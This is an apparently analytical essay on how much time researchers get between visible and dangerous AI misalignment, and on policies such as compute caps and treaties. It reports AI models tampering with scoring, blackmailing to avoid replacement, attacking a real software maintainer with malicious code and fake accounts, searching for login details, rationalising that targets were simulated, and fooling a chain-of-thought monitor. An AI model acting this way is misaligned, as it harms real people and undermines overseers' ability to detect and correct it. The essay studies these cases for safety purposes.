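John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed that a gradual transition makes alignment much easier. He thinks many of the fatal problems would stay hidden however long people experimented. Developers can train a model until they see no more misbehaviour, but this may remove only the visible signs of it. Wentworth would rather develop mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside a model. More time would help with that, but he thinks time spent watching weaker AI systems adds little, because researchers can already test theories on other goal-directed systems.

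Another participant replied that extra time is valuable as long as there is some chance it will reveal the last fatal problem. Wentworth answered that it would take a miracle for the number of hidden fatal problems to be exactly zero. If there are ten fatal problems, and each has a 10% chance of staying hidden no matter how much trial and error is done, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%. If each has a 30% chance, that falls to about 3%. The two sides therefore disagree about both how many such problems there are and how likely each is to stay hidden.

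Wentworth's argument is strongest for problems that a model has a reason to hide, and weaker for carelessness or cheating on tasks, which a model may show openly. Even for hidden problems, researchers could use the extra time to develop better ways of looking inside models, and to persuade colleagues that the danger is real by demonstrating visible problems.

### The record up to the summer of 2026

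By the middle of 2025, researchers had documented many cases of misbehaviour by AI models. METR described models that tampered with the scoring of a task instead of doing it. Anthropic showed that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Other laboratories could repeat these experiments, so the problems were visible.

Few people thought alignment problems were consequential yet. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

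The incidents of 2026 were more serious because they involved real targets. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security exercise. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

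Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs, which included nine of the ten runs in the incident. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

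Some warning signs had appeared earlier. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview searched for users' login details, and that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the summer's incidents. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour had also appeared only after a 24-hour alignment review, which Anthropic had added before using the model more widely inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Staff were using the model under monitoring when the behaviour appeared.

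### What Mythos 5 did when told the target was real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and their colleagues at the UK institute (2026) tried to find out why the model had attacked a real person. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful step, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulator without internet access.

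After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked separately, usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task. But it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With an explicit instruction not to attack as well, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Most of the other models tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions. This may be because alignment training affects a model's answers to direct questions more than its behavior during a long, difficult task. If so, researchers who rely on asking a model about its values may underestimate the problem.

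Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards conclusions that let a model finish its task. Their evidence for this is indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

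Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own Mythos 5 incident, though there the model stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic also found that a monitor reading the model's chain of thought after the event would have missed the attack, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions while a model is working, caught such behaviour reliably.

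### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that each included a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the most common reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Usual reason for not doing so |
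|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low score can have different causes. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it sometimes developed attacks and usually gave up because something stood in its way. Researchers can see the problem in such a model before it is able to do harm if they look at what it prepares as well as what it completes, and the alignment window depends on this kind of warning. Attempts became more common in OpenAI's more capable models.

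The low scores of Anthropic's newest models are harder to interpret. These models noticed much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The newer models' better behaviour could come from better alignment or from recognising the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different weakness. In 89% of runs, the model stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently when it thinks they are real.

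This gives some support to Wentworth's worry, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's training merely concealed the problem. Anthropic reports that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. But if future models recognise tests more reliably, problems that researchers can study now may become harder to see.

### METR's review and what it implies for premise 6

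On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

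The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Some examples that appear only in the internal version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

Their reasoning matters more for the alignment window than the word "low" does. If models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities, the safety margin shrinks every time they improve. It might last much longer if they were safe because developers had aligned them well.

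The record still gives a rough lower limit for d. Misbehaviour such as tampering with scores was visible by June 2025, and METR judged that it was probably not yet catastrophic in July 2026. At 1.1 powers of ten a year, effective compute grew by about 1.2 powers of ten in those 13 months. If METR is right and the growth rate is about right, a system dangerous through this kind of misbehaviour needs at least 16 times the effective compute of the system that first showed the problem.

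Premise 6 is therefore doubtful for problems that models show openly, because researchers have already had more than a year to study them. It is more plausible for problems that appear only once a model can carry out long plans or recognise a test. The severe failures of summer 2026 came only a few months, and perhaps 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, after the milder signs in Mythos Preview. They were reversible, but they show how quickly a known tendency can become more dangerous.

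### Does automated alignment research keep pace?

AI systems could do a growing share of alignment research, in which case a year of calendar time would contain more than a year of work at today's pace. The window model can include this. If automation makes software progress c times as fast and alignment research a times as fast, while hardware grows as before, then

alignment work in the window = a × d ÷ (0.6 + 0.5 × c)

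The result is in years of work at today's pace. For a distance of 2:

| Speed-up of software, c | Speed-up of alignment research, a | Window in years | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.43 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.9 |

If automation speeds up software and alignment research equally, more alignment work gets done between visible and consequential problems, even though that period is shorter, because hardware grows no faster than before. With an eightfold speed-up in software, alignment research needs to become only about 4.2 times as fast to get as much done as it would without automation, so the crucial question is whether it can speed up that much.

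In an Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model. This suggests that AI can make progress on alignment research when people choose the problem and define a score. But much of alignment lacks a trustworthy score. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model would behave well if it were sure that no one was watching. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Automated researchers could improve benchmark scores very quickly without making models any safer.

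AI models that do alignment research may also be unreliable. A model that produces excuses for finishing a security exercise might also produce excuses for declaring an alignment method successful. People would then have to check its work, which could become the slowest step. Adding researchers also wouldn't shorten some trials, such as watching how a system behaves over six months of real use.

Barak thinks companies won't be able to build an expert AI researcher first, let it solve alignment and only then release powerful AI. AI abilities are uneven, and many companies in many countries are developing and selling AI at the same time. He therefore expects AI to be deeply integrated into society, including in uses with great potential for harm, by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He also doubts that alignment depends on a single insight that an AI scientist could supply. It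 will more likely need many layers of protection, some of which companies have to build in advance. For example, finding weaknesses in software is of little use without a way to deliver secure updates.

Events since January 2025 are consistent with this view. Companies already give AI agents long tasks with little supervision, while METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Barak instead proposes always devoting a fixed, sufficiently large share of computing power to safety. That would let alignment research grow along with capability research, though more computing power doesn't solve the problem of measuring success.

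Wentworth was more pessimistic about timing. He argued that alignment research and AI research need similar skills, so AI will become good at the hard parts of both at about the same time, when an explosion in capability is already under way. The participant who answered him suggested that AI could help considerably before then if it automated half of both kinds of research. A leading company could also choose to use its AI researchers mainly for alignment, and some alignment work may need less computing than capability research. In the formula, a company can raise *a* by taking researchers and chips away from the work that raises *c*.

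### Do lessons survive a change of method?

More alignment work helps only if it still applies to the systems that turn out to be dangerous. Barak expects those systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current models, so he thinks researchers can develop and test safety methods now. For the same reason, he doubts that an approach will work on later models if it shows no signs of working on current ones. If Byrnes is right that a different kind of learning system will overtake language models, some of this work will be useless.

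The most specific lessons will probably transfer least. A training exercise that reduces biased reasoning in Claude may have no equivalent in a system that learns without human text. Reading a model's chain of thought would not work on a system that doesn't reason in words. Järviniemi and colleagues call such reading crucial to their investigation, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

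Safeguards outside the model should transfer better to new kinds of AI system, because a company can isolate a test from the internet, limit what a system may do without permission and keep records of its actions whatever method produced it. Experience with reporting incidents and allowing outside investigations would also be useful. These measures could still fail against a system much better than people at finding ways around them.

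A new method can also make problems easier to see. Before reasoning models, researchers had much less written reasoning to examine when a model misbehaved. The 2026 investigations depended on models that wrote out thousands of steps and on software that let researchers change the evidence and rerun the same situation. A later method might remove that advantage or provide a better one.

Suppose researchers have done three years of alignment work on language models when a new method arrives, and 30% of that work still applies. They start with the equivalent of 0.9 years of work. If the new method's window lasts half a year and nothing speeds up their research, they will have the equivalent of 1.4 years of work by the time the method becomes dangerous, compared with half a year if nothing carries over. With a window that short, the total depends mostly on how much of the earlier work still applies.

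## Policies that could lengthen the time available

Alignment researchers would have more time if governments or companies slowed hardware growth, the flow of new algorithmic ideas, or both. Hardware is easier to control because AI chips are expensive and come from a few factories, while an idea can spread in a conversation. A limit on hardware would add less time if AI could keep advancing quickly through new ideas alone.

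### How a cap on training runs loses its force

The simplest limit is a cap on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. Better software erodes such a cap, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year:

value of the cap in today's terms = cap × s^t

Here s is the factor by which software efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years. Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. If software efficiency triples each year, then after five years developers could stay under the cap and train a model that would take 3^5, or 243, times as much compute with today's methods. That is about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is in the range of the largest recent runs.

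Forethought calculated that the rate would have been slower, at one doubling every 13 months, if training runs had stayed the same size. At that rate, there would be about 4.6 doublings in five years, so the cap would be equivalent to only about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly software gain | Basis | Value after five years (FLOP) | Years until worth 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Byrnes's ceiling for core algorithms | 3.7 × 10^24 | 18 |
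| 1.9 | One doubling every 13 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.2 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^29 | 2 |

The last column also gives the alignment window under the cap for a problem that has just become visible and becomes dangerous once effective compute has grown 100-fold. That window was 1.8 years with hardware and software both growing as usual.

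If algorithmic progress depends on scale, a cap on training compute would stay effective for longer, because some of the measured progress comes from using the same methods in larger runs. That gain would not occur if the cap kept runs from growing. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied.

It is unclear how much better a cap would hold up. Forethought's 13-month figure is for runs of 10^18 FLOP, and the rate at 10^24 could be quite different. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) suspects that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, in which case growth in the size of runs would barely inflate their figures. He was writing about automated research, but the same reasoning suggests that a cap would erode almost as fast as companies' figures imply.

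A cap on the size of single training runs also leaves companies free to run many small experiments. At 35% of peak speed, a million H100 chips could complete about 3,000 training runs of 10^22 FLOP every day. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so limiting a company's total research compute would slow that progress more than limiting its largest run.

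### A treaty that also restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) proposes a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap AI training and restrict research. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

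The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Developers may not add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to a model that predates the treaty.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so using undeclared chips to exceed the cap would be impractical with current methods.

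Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons to do so. The first is that software steadily becomes more efficient. If its efficiency triples each year, the clusters that inspectors have to find shrink to a third of their size each year. At that rate, the 16-chip allowance would have to fall below a single chip within three years, and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous.

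Their second reason is that a large innovation could arrive with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of progress. The third is that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than neural networks.

Byrnes estimates that a human brain uses about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 20 years, which 16 H100s could perform in about six weeks. He allows that the first version of a brain-like method might be 200 times less efficient, in which case the same chips would need 24 years and the run would exceed the cap. A cap would therefore protect against a new method only while the method was still inefficient.

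The treaty would restrict research on better general training methods, training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It would exempt research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a small team working on an alternative method with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

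Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. A government could also misuse the powers to track chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think uncontrolled development of superintelligence would carry a greater risk of tyranny. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

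Forethought thinks the case for banning research is weaker if most software gains depend on larger training runs. Steady progress would then be less likely to undermine the cap, but a sudden innovation or a more efficient kind of AI still could.

The treaty has an emergency procedure for such a discovery. The head of its technical body can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore leave the cap ineffective by withholding approval.

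The proposal also depends on acting early. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. METR later found that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, which makes that assessment doubtful. Inspectors might now have to check what existing models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting new training runs. The number of powerful models is also growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

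### Letting compute grow while slowing ideas

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to hardware. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July and summarised its premise, that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, illustrates its recommended strategy, Plan A, with a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Companies make all their AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The project does not present this scenario as its best guess about the future.

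According to Forethought, the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, while regulators try to slow algorithmic progress. Slowing that progress would make the world more like the one described at the start, in which capability follows spending on chips and alignment researchers get more warning.

Hardware under Plan A grows by six powers of ten in nine years, or 0.67 a year, slightly above the historical rate assumed earlier. Even if software stopped improving, a hundredfold gap between visible and dangerous systems would close in three years, or in about two if software efficiency still doubled every year. Plan A would therefore need to slow the arrival of new ideas a great deal, or pause the growth of training runs at the right moments, to gain much time for any one problem.

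Forethought doubts that regulators could hold back ideas while compute grows, because larger runs make new methods easier to notice and more valuable. Under the cube-root rule used earlier, the planned millionfold growth in compute would make a scale-dependent method's advantage a hundred times larger, even if nobody improved the method further.

Publishing all research would have mixed effects on the time available to solve alignment. Any company could quickly copy a dangerous discovery, and regulators would find it hard to suppress. But outside researchers would learn of a jump in capabilities at about the same time as its discoverers, instead of months later when a product appeared.

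*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, welcomes wider public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. The plan describes in detail how governments would monitor everyone's chips, but this is of limited use unless they can also agree on when to stop a training run.

The two groups also differ on what one country could achieve alone. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He thinks this would slow China too, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

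### Would a pause build up a hardware overhang?

One argument against slowing down is that chips would accumulate in the meantime. If a cap held training runs at their present size for five years while the stock of chips grew fourfold a year, companies could train with about 1,000 times as much compute as soon as the cap ended. On this view, developers should build powerful AI as early as possible, while it still needs most of the available hardware and can improve only as fast as factories make more chips.

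Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that advanced AI would probably develop more gradually if it came soon, because the compute overhang would be smaller.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reply in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* that a shortage of hardware might not last, and that building stronger AI sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make it care about what its designers want. They think alignment takes work that has to be done in sequence, so researchers need time more than a steady supply of new models.

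They add that Altman contradicted his own justification by rushing to build far more computing hardware. The argument could be right even if he didn't follow it. But the construction boom makes it less relevant, since the argument was that developers should move while hardware was scarce.

Whether a pause helps depends largely on when it starts. Suppose a problem becomes dangerous at 100 times the effective compute at which it first appears. If the cap begins just after the problem appears, and software improvements don't close that gap first, researchers have five years to study it instead of 1.8, even if the thousandfold jump makes it dangerous the day the cap ends. If the cap begins so early that nobody sees the problem until the cap ends, the jump can carry developers past both points at once, leaving no time to study the problem before it becomes dangerous.

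The overhang argument was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers have since documented deception, cheating and unauthorised attacks in real models, and a pause would give them more time to work on these problems. A pause would help less with problems that appear only in stronger systems.

Governments could also keep the overhang small. The MIRI draft allows the United States and China to limit how many AI chips factories make each year, and a treaty could raise its cap in steps instead of lifting it all at once. Scher and colleagues think that if countries also dismantled their chips and factories, anyone who broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their draft keeps the chips because they think inspectors can monitor them and because existing AI is useful. The main danger is that the treaty might collapse suddenly, leaving its members with large stocks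 of chips and no limits on their use.

### Warnings of sudden software gains

A hardware limit might not stop a software intelligence explosion, which Forethought thinks could happen within months on existing chips. Governments would need warning of such an explosion, and in late 2026 that warning comes mainly from the AI companies themselves.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when two conditions hold. Its overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

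In an early November filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR considers it plausible that July's models had crossed it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was unsure in August, when the private version of its risk report called a more than twofold speed-up plausible.

The warning from the threshold may also come too late. Even with about a year of benchmark scores, METR could estimate the acceleration only roughly. But in the feedback model described earlier, software could become a thousand times as efficient in six months if r were 1.2.

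Measuring how much AI adds to researchers' work could give an earlier signal. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress takes four to nine times as much research labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company would therefore pass a threshold such as three times as much labour well before the pace of its overall progress doubled. But it would need a better measure than staff polls, which have proved unreliable.

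Outside audits can test a company's conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's autumn assessment examined Anthropic's internal data in much more depth, but the public can't see most of the key evidence. This is hard to fix, because evidence about how fast ideas are advancing can also reveal the ideas. Regulators could examine it in private, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Even a complete audit covers one company over a limited period, and would miss a discovery made elsewhere or a few weeks later.

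In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 4% on other research, including safety. They would then limit the share spent on capabilities, and estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up a longer-lasting arrangement such as Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

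A limit of this kind would slow experiments as well as large training runs. Under the earlier formula for labour and compute, with ρ at 0, cutting the capability share from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace of software progress. Auditors would have to decide what counts as capability research, which Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define. For example, a better way of training a model to follow safety rules may also make it better at other tasks. The limit would do little to slow ideas that need hardly any compute, such as a better prompt or tool for an existing model. For those, companies would have to keep testing models after release.
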